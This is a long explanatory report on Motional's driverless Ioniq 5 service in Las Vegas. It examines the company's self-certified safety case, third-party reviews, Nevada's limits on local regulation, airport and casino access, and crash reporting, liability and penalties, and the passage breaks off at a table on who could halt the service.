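With no official driving test to pass, Motional wrote its own argument. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) dates from the months when safety drivers were still in the cars on Uber. It summarises the company's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Motional's main claim is that its driving system is "absent of unreasonable risk", which allows for some crashes. Three narrower claims support it:

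- **Operate with Responsibility.** The company finds and manages risks, trains its staff and lets employees report dangers without fear of punishment.
- **Architect for Resilience.** No single failure of hardware or software creates an unreasonable risk.
- **Drive with Competency.** Within its operational design domain, the car drives at least as well as a competent human.

The second claim is the closest to Nevada's legal requirement that the car be able to reach a minimal risk condition. The Ioniq 5 has backup systems for braking, steering, computing and power. Two controllers, with separate power supplies and communication links, connect the driving software to the car and check for faults. If a fault is serious enough, the car stops itself, either slowing gently or braking as hard as it can, depending on the fault. A separate emergency braking system, with its own sensors, runs alongside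 the main one.

The self-assessment describes such a stop as "controlled deceleration and movement to a safe stop based on roadway conditions". This suggests that the car will leave the traffic lane when it can, but doesn't show how often it succeeds on a crowded boulevard.

Motional says its remote employees provide support in unusual situations but are not a failsafe. The car's software determines whether to follow their advice, though they can order a car to stop if it encounters conditions it wasn't designed to handle.

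The claim about competent driving is much harder to prove. Motional compares the system with data on expert human drivers, with general crash statistics and with its own risk models. It tracks collisions, near misses, harsh manoeuvres and compliance with traffic rules. The evidence comes from several kinds of testing:

| Test | What Motional does | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic simulation | Runs the software through invented scenarios | Rare events, and events too dangerous to stage |
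| Resimulation | Replays events recorded on the road with new software | Checking whether an update would have handled a real event better or worse |
| Closed course | Stages chosen situations with a real car | Confirming that the simulations match reality |
| Public roads | Drives with a safety driver in ordinary traffic | Finding hazards that nobody had thought of |

Each major software release goes through the equivalent of 15 years of simulated driving. Promising daily versions become release candidates, and the best candidate undergoes longer validation before it drives an empty car.

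Motional says it draws on several standards, mainly UL 4600, which sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. ISO 26262 covers electronic failures, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges a situation, for example because low sun dazzles a camera. These standards help a company ask the right questions about safety, but they don't set a maximum crash rate for robotaxis.

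Motional's self-assessment and safety page both refer to benchmarks and acceptance criteria, but neither gives the figures, the cars' scores, or the number of times a safety driver had to take over. They also don't list the streets, speeds and weather that make up the design domain in Las Vegas. The self-assessment describes in detail how the company reaches its decisions but gives little indication of how close those decisions were. Motional has also published a white paper with a more detailed overview of the safety case.

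Motional's Safety Review Board, whose members lead departments across the company, decides whether the cars are safe enough to run without a driver. It approves the safety case, accepts any remaining risk and gives the final go-ahead for driverless service, so it could have stopped the launch. But its members work for a company that had promised driverless rides by the end of 2026 and needed them for its business. That is the usual reason to want a second opinion, though it doesn't mean their judgement is wrong. An employee who sees an immediate danger can file a "Red Button" report, which may lead the company to ground a car or the whole fleet.

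### What the mileage can show

In its self-assessment, Motional reports more than two million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. The company's safety page lists a later total of more than 2.6 million miles, all supervised.

The safety record is hard to interpret because safety drivers were supervising the cars. A driver who brakes in time prevents a crash that would have counted against the system, so the record reflects the software and the human together. It also counts only at-fault crashes, which may leave out cases where the car stops abruptly for no good reason and is hit from behind. The self-assessment doesn't explain who assigned fault.

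The miles come from several generations of cars and software. Over 100,000 people rode in Motional's cars on the Lyft app in Las Vegas between 2018 and 2023, mostly before the current robotaxi was in service. Hyundai's *How Motional’s Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible* (2026) also describes a move to an "end-to-end" software system, in which a trained model does work previously split among separate programs. Miles driven by the older software are therefore weaker evidence about the safety of the new software.

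Even without these problems, two million miles is a small sample. When an event has not occurred in a given number of miles, a standard rule of thumb sets the upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by that number. For two million miles without an at-fault incident, the limit would be about one incident every 670,000 miles. The record can support a claim about ordinary collisions but shows almost nothing about deaths, because American traffic kills only a little more than one person per 100 million miles. An average human driver would very probably cover two million miles without killing anyone.

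Trips with an empty driver's seat would be better evidence. Motional says that in 2023 it offered selected Uber customers "fully driverless rides" in Las Vegas with no vehicle operator "in the left seat", but that wording doesn't rule out an employee in the right seat.

The self-assessment also cites studies by Motional's peers that found lower crash rates. Those results show that a robotaxi can be safer than a human driver, but not that Motional's is.

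### What TÜV SÜD, Hyundai and Uber reviewed

Shortly before the launch, Motional announced that TÜV SÜD, Hyundai and Uber had completed reviews. Hyundai owns most of Motional and builds the car, and Uber sells the rides, so only TÜV SÜD has no stake in the service. On its safety page, Motional describes the work of TÜV SÜD and Uber under the heading of independent reviews but doesn't mention a review by Hyundai.

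TÜV SÜD assessed Motional's safety case programme, which is how the company creates and maintains its safety argument, and confirmed that it conformed to an industry guide. It also assessed the structure of the driverless safety case and reviewed supporting evidence against set criteria. Motional reports that TÜV SÜD's overall finding was that the structure "aligns with relevant industry best practices".

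That finding is narrower than a judgment that the cars are safe, because a well-structured argument can still rely on a test that missed something important. TÜV SÜD did look at evidence, so its assessment was more than a paperwork check, but Motional doesn't say in its summary which evidence, what the criteria were or whether the assessors found any gaps. It also doesn't mention TÜV SÜD riding in the cars or testing them on the road.

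The outside assessor used a guide written by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group in which both Motional and Uber take part. AVSC (2025) describes it as a method for judging whether the arguments in a safety case are credible, well supported and in line with what the industry and regulators expect. The guide includes examples to help assessors find gaps and weigh uncertainties.

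Other companies use the same arrangement. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme against the consortium's guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. Motional and Waymo both chose to be audited, which shows some willingness to face scrutiny. But the client reports the result, so the public would be less likely to hear about an audit that went badly.

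TÜV SÜD has worked with Motional for years. In 2021, after an 18-month assessment of vehicle safety, functional safety and cybersecurity, it granted the company an "AV Permit" for part of its fleet to run driverless tests in Las Vegas. James (2021) covered the award that April in *Motional awarded AV permit from TÜV Süd for Las Vegas robotaxi trial*. The permit's name is misleading, since only the state can permit a car to use Nevada's roads. TÜV SÜD noted that US law did not require an outside assessment before such tests and that Motional had volunteered for one.

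The 2021 permit applied to an earlier car. For the Ioniq 5, Motional hired TÜV SÜD again as part of a multi-year evaluation, in which TÜV SÜD's assessors were to review the company's processes, system designs and data. Because of the long relationship, the assessors know the system well, but TÜV SÜD also has a financial interest in keeping Motional as a customer.

### Uber's guidelines for its partners

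Uber's review had more practical force than TÜV SÜD's, because a refusal would have left Motional's cars without paying customers.

Uber (2025) describes the process in three phases. In the planning phase, the partner writes a Safety Plan for a specific service. The plan covers the proposed operation and its map, the partner's approach to safety, its compliance with laws and standards, its response to incidents and the safety figures it will report. Uber then visits the partner for a walkthrough and a demonstration, receives the final plan and makes a safety recommendation before the cars join the app. Once the service is running, the partner reports collisions, other safety incidents, traffic citations and complaints to Uber every month. The guidelines don't commit Uber to publishing these reports.

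Uber says it evaluates the "credibility and integrity" of what the partner submits "without verifying assumptions and artifacts", so it doesn't check the underlying evidence or whether the vehicle is ultimately safe. The guidelines prescribe no single standard or metric. The partner remains responsible for ensuring that the vehicle is safe enough for public roads, and Uber asks it to certify that it can meet that responsibility.

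The different checks also depend on one another. A complete safety case will typically satisfy the part of Uber's guidelines on the partner's approach to safety, and a partner may also cite its formal certifications of compliance with state law as supporting evidence. In Nevada the company itself makes that certification, so Motional could use its own statement to the state as evidence in Uber's review. The four checks provide less assurance than four independent ones would, because a mistake in Motional's test data could go undetected in all of them.

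Uber still has reasons to be careful, because a serious crash would damage its brand and it has other robotaxi suppliers in Las Vegas. The demonstration lets its staff see the cars drive, and the monthly figures could reveal a problem that the plan missed.

### Should the government test the cars?

Uber and Motional both defend letting developers argue the case for their own cars' safety. Uber mainly argues that its partners understand their own operations best and that only they can determine the right basis for a conclusion about safety. Ali Ghasemzadeh, Motional's enterprise safety director, calls the safety case "a living argument" rather than a checklist. His point has some force because a robotaxi's software changes often, and a certificate from an official test would apply to a version that the company may replace within weeks. Motional reviews its case whenever it changes the software,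 the hardware or the area it serves.

The approach can also cover things that a road test would miss, such as cybersecurity, maintenance and the training of remote staff. The Reason Foundation's defence of Nevada's law fits this view, since the state sets the duty and leaves the company to prove that it has met it.

Germany approves Level 4 cars in two stages, according to tarantas.news' *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam*. The vehicle must first pass a technical inspection and get type approval. A separate authorisation then sets the area where it may drive without a driver. In a trial in Berlin, an automated car called EDGAR completed its route safely while independent experts watched how it perceived traffic and made decisions. Dirk Stenkamp, president of TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, argues for a public examination. He says safety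 depends on how reliably a car detects and interprets its surroundings, as well as on its technology, and that experts should see this for themselves. Both his members, who would sell many of the inspections, and the companies that would prefer to avoid them have a commercial interest in the matter.

Some developers want an outside assessment without a government test. Autonomous Vehicle International calls self-certification the industry's accepted standard and describes Gatik, a driverless trucking company, as going further. TÜV SÜD reviewed Gatik's safety case under its own framework, which includes the operational design domain (the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself). Such an assessment can make a company's claims easier to trace, but a developer that wants to hide problems can choose not to buy one.

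No road test can be long enough to find rare failures, and Motional's mileage has the same weakness. A car that makes a fatal error once every million miles would pass a 20-mile test 99.998% of the time, so a pass would not prove that the car was safer than a human driver.

An examiner could still find common failures. A staged test can show whether a car gives way to an ambulance, follows a police officer's hand signals or gets out of the traffic lane when an engineer disables a sensor. NHTSA's work on ASCEND suggests that the federal regulator thinks tests like these are feasible. The tests would set a minimum, and companies would still need a safety case for everything above it. The most useful test for Nevada would be the safe stop, because the state's driverless exception depends on it.

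A published threshold would let the public judge whether Motional's Safety Review Board had set a high enough standard, which people can't judge from TÜV SÜD's reported finding or Uber's guidelines. Motional already measures its system against human benchmarks and has criteria for deciding when it is ready, so publishing those criteria with the results would require no new test. It would also reveal little about how the software works. The Las Vegas resident who asked for Tesla's crashes per million miles wanted a number that outsiders could compare, but such numbers can mislead. A company that drives only on quiet streets will look better than one that drives on the Strip, and companies may count fault differently.

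States can require more than Nevada does. In California, regulators review a company's application before it can remove the driver. Nevada's DMV cannot add requirements of its own, so the state would need a new law to require a driving test or a published safety threshold.

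## What can the county, the city, the airport and the casinos decide?

Since 2017, Nevada law has barred Clark County and the City of Las Vegas from licensing, taxing or capping driverless cars. They keep their ordinary powers over business licences, land use and traffic rules that apply to every motorist. The county can also decide which robotaxi companies may serve Harry Reid International Airport, which it owns. It has admitted Zoox and Waymo, but Motional's cars don't yet go there. Casinos control the pick-up areas on their own land.

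### Two local governments on one route

Town Square, the airport and most of the Strip are in the unincorporated county, where the county commission does the work of a city council. The City of Las Vegas, which includes Downtown, begins near Sahara Avenue. On the hypothetical trip from Resorts World to Fremont Street, the car would enter the city within the first mile or so.

### What state law takes away

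Two sections of the 2017 act limit local governments. NRS 482A.110(2) bars them from imposing a tax, a fee or "any other requirement" on an autonomous vehicle, its driving system or the person who operates it. The ban applies to every autonomous vehicle, including test cars and cars that give free rides.

Under NRS 706B.290, a local government may not tax a company with a network company permit, charge it fees or make it get a local permit for the rides its state permit covers. The local government may impose other requirements only if they are "of general applicability to all persons who operate a motor vehicle" in its area.

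Under that test, the county could ban stopping on a stretch of Las Vegas Boulevard if the ban covered all vehicles. A ban that covered only taxis, ride-hailing cars and robotaxis would probably not bind the robotaxis, even though it treated them like their competitors, because it would not apply to ordinary motorists.

The rule on taxes and fees is stricter still, because it has no general exception for charges that everyone pays. If the city charged $1 for every commercial ride, it apparently couldn't collect that charge from a robotaxi company. The statute allows only ordinary business licence fees, airport fees and three named taxes, two of which are part of the governmental services tax that owners pay when they register a vehicle.

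| Local measure | Can the county or city do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Require a local permit for driverless rides | No | The state permit is enough |
| Cap the number of robotaxis on the Strip | No | The cap would not apply to all motorists |
| Charge a fee for each robotaxi ride | No | No exception covers it |
| Close a street to all traffic for an event | Yes | The closure applies to everyone |
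| Require an ordinary business licence | Yes | The statute expressly allows it |
| Require a permit and fee at the airport | Yes | The statute expressly allows it |
| Decide where a robotaxi depot may be built | Probably | The decision concerns land, not driving |

The exceptions in NRS 706B.290 begin with the words "Nothing in this section", so they don't expressly override the flat ban in NRS 482A.110(2). A robotaxi company could therefore argue that a county-owned airport cannot charge it a fee. The argument is weak because lawmakers passed both sections in the same bill, and the airport exception would be almost pointless at Harry Reid if the ban overrode it.

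### Business licences and depots

The county and the city may each require a robotaxi company to hold a business licence, but only on the same terms as any other business. Neither could make the licence depend on a driving test or a maximum fleet size.

Local governments have more influence over the places where companies charge, clean and repair their cars. On 2 December, the day Motional's driverless service began, the Las Vegas City Council unanimously approved a robotaxi yard in the Arts District, a neighbourhood just south of the Downtown casinos. According to Focal News' *Las Vegas Council Greenlights Robotaxi Yard in Arts District* (2026), the site is a 1.09-acre lot between South Main Street and Commerce Street. The council's conditions included money for public art, a pedestrian walkway, streetscape upgrades and a wrought-iron fence instead of a brick wall.

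Business owners, landlords and artists packed City Hall to oppose the charging depot, and many said they had learned of it only days earlier. In Focal News' *Las Vegas Council Approves Robotaxi Charging Depot in Arts District* (2026), the developer, Voltare, describes a 50-space facility for a single operator "such as Zoox or Waymo", with no public charging. The president of the Arts District's board objected to losing the site as a public space. Mayor Shelley Berkley asked whether any condition protected a prominent mural nearby, and Voltare's spokesperson acknowledged that none did.

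The council could have rejected the yard, but it couldn't control how many robotaxis use the streets around it. Its power over land use is also untested against a network company that owns its depot. Such a company might claim that NRS 706B.290 exempts it from zoning conditions because they don't apply to "all persons who operate a motor vehicle". A court would probably reject a reading that let robotaxi companies build wherever they liked. The question didn't arise here because the applicant was the landowner, Storybook Retail, not a network company.

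Berkley has otherwise welcomed the industry. When Waymo announced it was coming to Las Vegas, she praised the city's history of "forward-thinking innovation" (Future Transport-News, *Waymo to launch in Las Vegas, Detroit and San Diego*).

### What the airport has decided

An airport or its governing body may require a network company to get a permit, pay a fee and meet "any other requirement" to operate there. The county's Department of Aviation runs Harry Reid, so the county can impose these requirements at the terminals but not on the Strip. The department also runs Henderson Executive Airport, a smaller airfield that the Nevada Transportation Authority included in its notices for Waymo and Aviari.

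Zoox became the first driverless company to serve Harry Reid on 3 September 2026. It had spent several months testing and mapping the area while working with the department to meet the airport's requirements, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*. At Terminal 1, Zoox drops passengers at the departures level and collects them on Level 0, below baggage claim. At Terminal 3, it does both on Level 0. James Chrisley, the county's director of aviation, said the service would help the airport understand how driverless cars work alongside its other kinds of transport.

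Waymo followed in October. According to McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*, both terminals have designated zones for autonomous vehicles on the ground level. From there, passengers can ride anywhere in Waymo's 24-square-mile service area, which includes the main resort corridors and Downtown.

The Vegas Loop, a system of cars in tunnels run by Elon Musk's Boring Company, is an example of how the airport admits a new operator. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boring Co. Vegas Loop begins Reid airport rides* reports that the department approved the company's application for an "Automated Vehicle Identification" permit, which is for identifying vehicles electronically, not for self-driving. The Loop could drop passengers off right away, but it had to install a transponder in every car before it could pick anyone up. The airport also chose the pick-up areas.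 Robotaxi companies may well go through similar steps.

The DMV's exclusive authority over self-driving technology applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which probably limits what the airport can demand. The airport can assign a robotaxi to a bay and charge for each visit, but a company could challenge a rule requiring a particular sensor or software test. A company that wants access to the airport has little reason to bring that challenge.

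### Why Motional doesn't serve the airport

Neither Motional nor Uber has publicly explained why the cars don't go to the airport. The most likely legal reason is that the network company behind the rides, probably Aviari, doesn't yet have the department's authorisation. AviationPros lists Aviari among the companies that must get their own authorisation, so Uber's existing airport service with human drivers apparently doesn't cover driverless cars.

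This doesn't mean the department turned Motional down. The driverless service is only days old, and Zoox had been carrying passengers in Las Vegas for about a year before it reached the terminals. Motional also has practical reasons to wait, because its fleet is small and its service starts at noon, too late for travellers with morning flights.

Motional's predecessor, Aptiv, was at the airport long before its rivals. In January 2020, it announced a pilot at Harry Reid, then called McCarran, to carry selected passengers in its self-driving cars (Craig 2020, *McCarran trials self-driving*). Nevada didn't let Motional test without a safety driver until that November, so the pilot presumably began with someone at the wheel. The pilot shows that the airport was open to the technology early on, but it gives Motional no right to bring driverless cars there now.

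### Casino pick-up areas

The limits on local governments don't apply to private landowners. A casino can turn robotaxis away, send them to a particular bay or give one company better access than another. The network company permit lets its holder sell rides, but nothing in chapter 706B gives the holder a right to send cars onto private property.

This matters more on the Strip than in most places, because many resorts have their pick-up areas on their own land, well back from the road. Besides the zones at Resorts World and Encore, Uber listed the Westgate resort, east of the Strip, as a pick-up point in March. Downtown, the cars stopped at the kerb. Motional therefore depends largely on casino owners for pick-ups around the Strip and on public streets Downtown.

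Casinos can also favour a partner. Techyes' *Zoox amazon robotaxi las vegas public* reports that Resorts World and AREA15, an entertainment complex west of the Strip, created zones only for Zoox, with a "concierge" to help passengers. At Resorts World, Motional got a place in the shared ride-hailing zone. A resort could refuse a pick-up point to its partner's rivals, and the robotaxi laws give neither the county nor the NTA an obvious power to overrule the resort.

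A casino can set stricter kerb rules than the state's, but it can't waive the state's rules. If it wanted empty robotaxis to queue within 50 feet of its taxi stand, the robotaxi company would need permission from the NTA's chair or the chair's designee under NAC 706B.395.

NAC 706B.400, which bans waiting for customers in loading zones, is a further obstacle to such queues. If a bay legally counts as a loading zone, cars might not be allowed to wait there for the next customer, even if a casino has reserved it for one company. The company could ask the NTA for an exception, which the NTA's regulations allow for good cause.

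Unlike the taxi-stand rule, the loading-zone rule doesn't mention dropping passengers off. Read literally, it could stop a robotaxi from using the zone to let passengers out. It's very unlikely that the drafters meant that, and traffic laws often distinguish "standing" from a brief stop to drop someone off.

The ban on soliciting also limits a company's concierge, who may help a guest find a booked car but may not draw passers-by into a particular car or block access to another company's vehicles.

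### The county's complaint and the case for state rules

Clark County objected to this division of power just before the NTA's August vote. A county spokesperson told Gioino that the county doesn't authorise robotaxis on its roads but is "directly impacted" by them. The spokesperson said the services affected included the fire department, the business licence department and the airport, and that the county was trying to work out how best to accommodate the cars.

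The complaint is strongest for the fire department. The county can require a business licence and control access to the airport, but it has no comparable power over a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine on an ordinary street. It can enforce the traffic rules that apply to everyone, but it can't set special conditions for the company to meet before the cars arrive. The Nevada Transportation Authority requires each company to provide a 24-hour emergency contact, which addresses part of this concern. The county's known decisions about robotaxis since then have been about the airport.

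The county could also have protested the applications, but on Hartung's reading of the law, an objection about congestion or emergency services would have failed.

The main argument for uniform state rules is that robotaxis routinely cross local boundaries. Under local permitting, the ride from Resorts World to Fremont Street could require permits from both the county and the city, and a trip to Henderson might require a third. If one government capped the number of robotaxis, empty cars might wait just across the boundary. Different technical requirements on either side of Sahara Avenue would make the software harder to test, with no clear gain in safety. Kristopher Sanchez, whose state department includes the NTA, described Nevada's system as offering "a clear process for innovation while maintaining regulatory oversight".

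This argument works better for technology than for traffic. A car's ability to detect a pedestrian shouldn't depend on which council governs the street, but the amount of kerb space on the Strip is a local problem that no state agency has taken on. The DMV can't add requirements, and the NTA has refused to consider whether the combined fleets are too large. Lawmakers also barred the county from acting, so nobody is in charge of deciding how many robotaxis the Strip can hold.

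Lawmakers could fix that without bringing back local permits by letting the county and the city apply the same kerb fees and stopping rules to taxis, ride-hailing cars and robotaxis. The state would keep control of the vehicles and their software.

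## What happens after a crash, a traffic offence or a complaint?

After a serious crash involving a driverless Motional car, police and fire crews secure the car, and Motional has five days to report the crash to NHTSA. Any traffic ticket should go to the company, not the passenger. The company that sells the ride must carry at least $1.5 million in insurance per crash. Nevada's penalties are weakest when the driving software is at fault. The DMV can fine a company up to $2,500, and it is doubtful whether the NTA can suspend a permit over a software problem.

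Suppose a driverless Ioniq 5 is carrying a passenger north on the Strip at 9 p.m. on Saturday 12 December 2026. Near Sahara Avenue, it moves into the next lane and hits the side of another car. An ambulance takes the other driver to hospital, and a truck tows the damaged car. The passenger is unhurt. This example assumes, as seems likely, that Aviari holds the network company permit and Motional owns the Ioniq 5.

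### What police and fire crews do

In its Nevada plan for first responders, Motional (2026) makes its own staff the first point of contact. On driverless trips on the Strip, employees would follow directly behind the robotaxi in a "trail car", so they could reach a crash within seconds. The plan provides for trail cars only on the Strip, so after a crash on Fremont Street, responders would call Motional's 24-hour emergency line and wait for a team. The plan predates the December launch, and Motional may have changed this arrangement since.

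If no employee is there to help, responders follow these steps:

1. Approach from the side and chock the wheels. The electric car makes no engine noise, so it may seem to be off when it can still move.
2. Try the doors. If they are locked and time is critical, break the front left window and unlock the car from inside. Otherwise, call Motional.
3. Sit in the driver's seat and put the car in park.
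4. Press the red button between the front seats to disengage the automated driving system, then check that its icon has gone from the main display. Some cars don't have this button.
5. Turn the car off with the ignition button. If that fails, disconnect the negative cable of the 12-volt battery under the hood.
6. Hand the car over to Motional's staff after the incident.

A packet under one of the front sun visors contains the registration, proof of insurance, a quick reference guide and a form for exchanging details with another driver.

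Moving the car is harder than turning it off. In driverless mode, a person can't move the steering wheel or the pedals. Motional wants its own staff to move the car, but in an emergency a firefighter can pull the red button back up and use a key to select manual mode. The written steps don't include the key's location, which could delay firefighters if the Ioniq 5 were blocking an ambulance on the Strip.

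The plan mainly covers a car that has already stopped. It doesn't explain how an officer can make a moving robotaxi pull over. Neither chapter 482A nor chapter 706B requires a company to write such a plan.

### Who gets the ticket?

If an officer decides that the Ioniq 5 changed lanes unsafely, responsibility for the offence depends on who legally counts as the driver. Nevada law defines the driver as whoever engages the automated driving system, but a natural person who engages a fully autonomous vehicle counts only if that person also owns it. The Nevada Legislature enacted this definition in Assembly Bill 69 in 2017, and Justia's *NRS 484A.080* (2025) shows that it is still the law. The definition is narrower than the summary at the front of the act, which suggests that the car's owner is responsible.

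Owning the car therefore doesn't by itself make someone the driver. A private owner who starts a Level 4 car would be its driver, even while sitting in the back seat, but an owner who lends the car to a friend might not be.

Neither the passenger on the Strip nor a Motional employee who switched on the system at the depot is the driver, because neither owns the Ioniq 5. But the exclusion covers only natural persons, so a company could be the driver. Motional is the best candidate because it owns the car and runs the system, so a ticket issued to Motional fits the text.

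Motional could dispute the ticket by arguing that the passenger caused the system to engage when she started the trip. Because the law doesn't count her as the driver, the car would then have no driver. A court would probably avoid that result. Lawmakers kept network companies subject to the laws on operating a motor vehicle and can hardly have meant to leave nobody responsible for obeying them.

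An ordinary traffic fine would have little effect on a company of Motional's size, and a company has no driving licence to lose. Yet a single offence by a robotaxi can matter more than one by a human driver, because other cars in the fleet may run the same software. Uber asks its partners for their traffic citations every month, but the crash reports that chapter 706B requires don't cover citations.

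### Which reports are due, and which are public?

| Recipient | What the company must report | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada DMV | A crash during testing that injures someone or causes more than $750 in estimated damage | 10 business days after the crash | Nothing from the DMV, unless the company consents or a court orders disclosure |
| NTA | A summary of crashes during rides in the first 6 and 12 months of service | 7 and 13 months after the company gets its permit | Combined figures for all companies, in the NTA's reports to lawmakers |
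| NHTSA | A serious crash | 5 calendar days after the company learns of it | Most of the report |
| NHTSA | A less serious crash with property damage | The 15th of the following month | Most of the report |

The Nevada DMV would probably receive no autonomous vehicle crash report about the collision on the Strip. The 10-day rule, the state's fastest reporting rule, applies to whoever is responsible for testing a vehicle, and a paid public ride seems to count as operation rather than testing. If the collision had happened on a test drive, the company would have had to submit the police report or, if the police hadn't written one, the state's standard crash form.

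The confidentiality rule of the Nevada DMV covers only its own copies, so it doesn't prevent the police from releasing their report.

The NTA receives its summaries much later. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2025), the current text of chapter 706B, a company reports how many crashes occurred during its rides and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries and for property damage. The summaries don't have to describe any crash or its cause. They are meant to help the NTA judge whether the $1.5 million insurance minimum is high enough.

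The figures may be a poor guide even to that. The company counts crashes from when it begins operating, but the reporting deadlines run from the date of the permit. If it took the full 120 days allowed to start service, its report on the first six months would be due after only about three months of operation. Injury claims can also take longer than a few months to settle, so the early averages may leave out the most expensive ones.

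The NTA must send lawmakers combined figures by 1 December each year. This year's deadline fell the day before Motional's driverless launch, so when the legislature meets in February 2027, the latest report will contain nothing about the service. Under the law, a company also does not have to submit any summaries after the one covering its first 12 months.

The NTA may hear about individual crashes sooner, because its August conditions include crash reporting.

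### The federal report

Federal reporting is faster and more open. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to companies NHTSA has named, including Motional and Hyundai's American subsidiary. They must report a crash within five calendar days if it kills someone, sends anyone to hospital for treatment, sets off an airbag, leaves any vehicle needing a tow, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being struck. This applies if the automated driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so they must still report a crash if a human took over just before it.

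Either the hospital trip or the tow would be enough to make the collision on the Strip reportable. If Motional learned of it that night, its report would be due on Thursday 17 December. Only one of the companies involved has to file, unless another has materially different information. If Motional later learned that the injury was worse than it had reported, it would have to send an update by the 15th of the following month.

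The order also covers crashes in which the robotaxi touches nothing. If two cars collided behind an Ioniq 5 that had braked sharply, NHTSA would count the Ioniq 5 as involved when its braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the collision. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

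NHTSA publishes the reports in monthly data files. A company may ask the agency to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. The last two are often the details outsiders most want.

The public report on a Waymo crash in Las Vegas in July 2026, for example, leaves out the street names and the exact day but keeps Waymo's account of what happened. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces that account. Waymo says its car was slowing for a stop sign with its right turn signal on when an SUV came up from behind, moved to the right and hit it. The SUV then struck a utility pole and rolled back into the Waymo car. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

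### What the federal data can show about Motional

The federal files list the company that reported each crash, so anyone can look up Motional's crashes. They are a useful check on its claim to have had no at-fault incidents, because companies must report crashes regardless of fault. If another driver hit a Motional car, the crash would be missing from the company's count but could appear in NHTSA's.

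The files can't yet show much about the driverless service. Any crash in December will appear only in a later release, and earlier reports mostly concern supervised driving.

A raw crash count also doesn't account for how far a company's vehicles drive. A company with 20 crashes may be safer than one with five if it drives ten times as far. NHTSA notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies don't have to report their mileage or how many vehicles they run. Counts are also hard to compare over time, because NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules in June 2025 and dropped some minor crashes.

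### Who pays for the damage?

NRS 706B.300 requires Aviari, as the network company, to have at least $1.5 million of insurance for each crash during a ride. That amount has to cover everyone's injuries and property damage together. If a collision left three people with losses of $700,000 each, the total would be $2.1 million, $600,000 more than the minimum policy. The injured people could still claim the rest from a company responsible for the crash, because the minimum doesn't limit what that company owes.

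The requirement applies from the moment the company accepts a ride request until the last passenger gets out. It covers a car on its way to collect a customer, but not an empty car returning to its depot. If the Ioniq 5 had hit the other car on that return trip, the law would have required only Nevada's ordinary cover of $25,000 for one injured person. Motional or Aviari may well carry more than that.

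Having insurance doesn't settle who is at fault. Chapter 482A includes two protections for manufacturers, but neither seems to help much in this example:

- **The carmaker.** If a third party converts an ordinary car into an autonomous one, the original manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that the conversion caused. Hyundai builds the robotaxi itself, so it would struggle to describe the car as someone else's conversion.
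- **The developer.** If an unauthorised third party modifies an automated driving system, its original developer isn't liable for a defect caused by the modification. This could protect Motional if a hacker altered its software, but not if the software was faulty from the start.

Neither protection applies if the defect was already in the original product. Otherwise, the chapter leaves the question to ordinary injury and product liability law. The other driver might claim that Motional operated the car negligently, that its software was defective, or both.

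The passenger could be an important witness. Aviari may not give her name to the other driver simply because he asks. It may disclose her identity if she agrees, if the law requires it, or if Aviari needs to defend its terms of use or investigate a breach of them.

### How to complain

A passenger can complain to the company, the NTA or both. The company must have a complaint system available during normal business hours in Nevada. Motional's cars run until 10 p.m., so the law doesn't guarantee that anyone would answer a complaint about an evening crash that same night.

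People outside the car can complain too. The NTA's regulations, in the Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2019), define a complainant broadly enough to include the other driver or a pedestrian who had to jump out of the way. They set separate procedures for informal and formal complaints. A formal complaint can lead to an investigation by NTA staff and, if there is probable cause, a public hearing and interim relief.

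A complaint is worth making even if the person doesn't want money, because the statute gives the NTA access to a company's records for investigating complaints. If the passenger reported that the car had swerved twice before the collision, the NTA could ask for the trip record and any similar complaints.

### What the penalties cover

The DMV may fine a company up to $2,500 for violating chapter 482A or its regulations. Knowingly falsifying a document filed with the DMV is also a gross misdemeanour. The chapter doesn't make clear whether a company that ran 50 unlawful cars would face one fine or 50.

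The NTA's maximum fine is 40 times as large, at $100,000 per violation, and the NTA may also suspend or revoke a permit. But NRS 706B.280 allows these penalties only if the violation is wilful and endangers public safety "in a manner unrelated to the provisions of chapter 482A". Before setting a fine, the NTA must consider the company's size, the severity of the violation, any efforts to correct it and the company's record. Violating chapter 706B is not a crime.

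These conditions exclude a lot of misconduct. The section doesn't seem to allow even a small fine for a company that deliberately overcharged riders, because overcharging is wilful but doesn't endanger anyone. A company that knowingly sent out cars with bald tyres would fit the conditions much better.

Errors in the driving software are the hardest case. They are rarely wilful, though they could become so if managers knew about the danger and kept the cars running. Even then, the company could argue that the danger was related to chapter 482A, which lets only the DMV regulate the technology. NRS 706B.170 forbids a network company to connect passengers to a car that doesn't comply with chapter 482A, but the penalty section seems to stop the NTA from punishing the company for the resulting danger.

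The NTA could answer that the danger from an unsafe lane change by a working system is "unrelated" to chapter 482A. The chapter's driverless exception concerns only what happens when the system fails, so such a lane change doesn't breach it. This is a clever reading of a badly drafted statute, but it fits poorly with the decision to give the DMV sole authority over the technology.

### Who could stop the service quickly?

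If NHTSA's data and complaints to the NTA suggested more unsafe lane changes by Motional's cars, several bodies could respond. The two most clearly able to act the same day are the companies that earn money from the rides.

| Who | What it could do | How fast | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motional | Ground one car or the whole fleet | Immediately | Depends on its own judgement |
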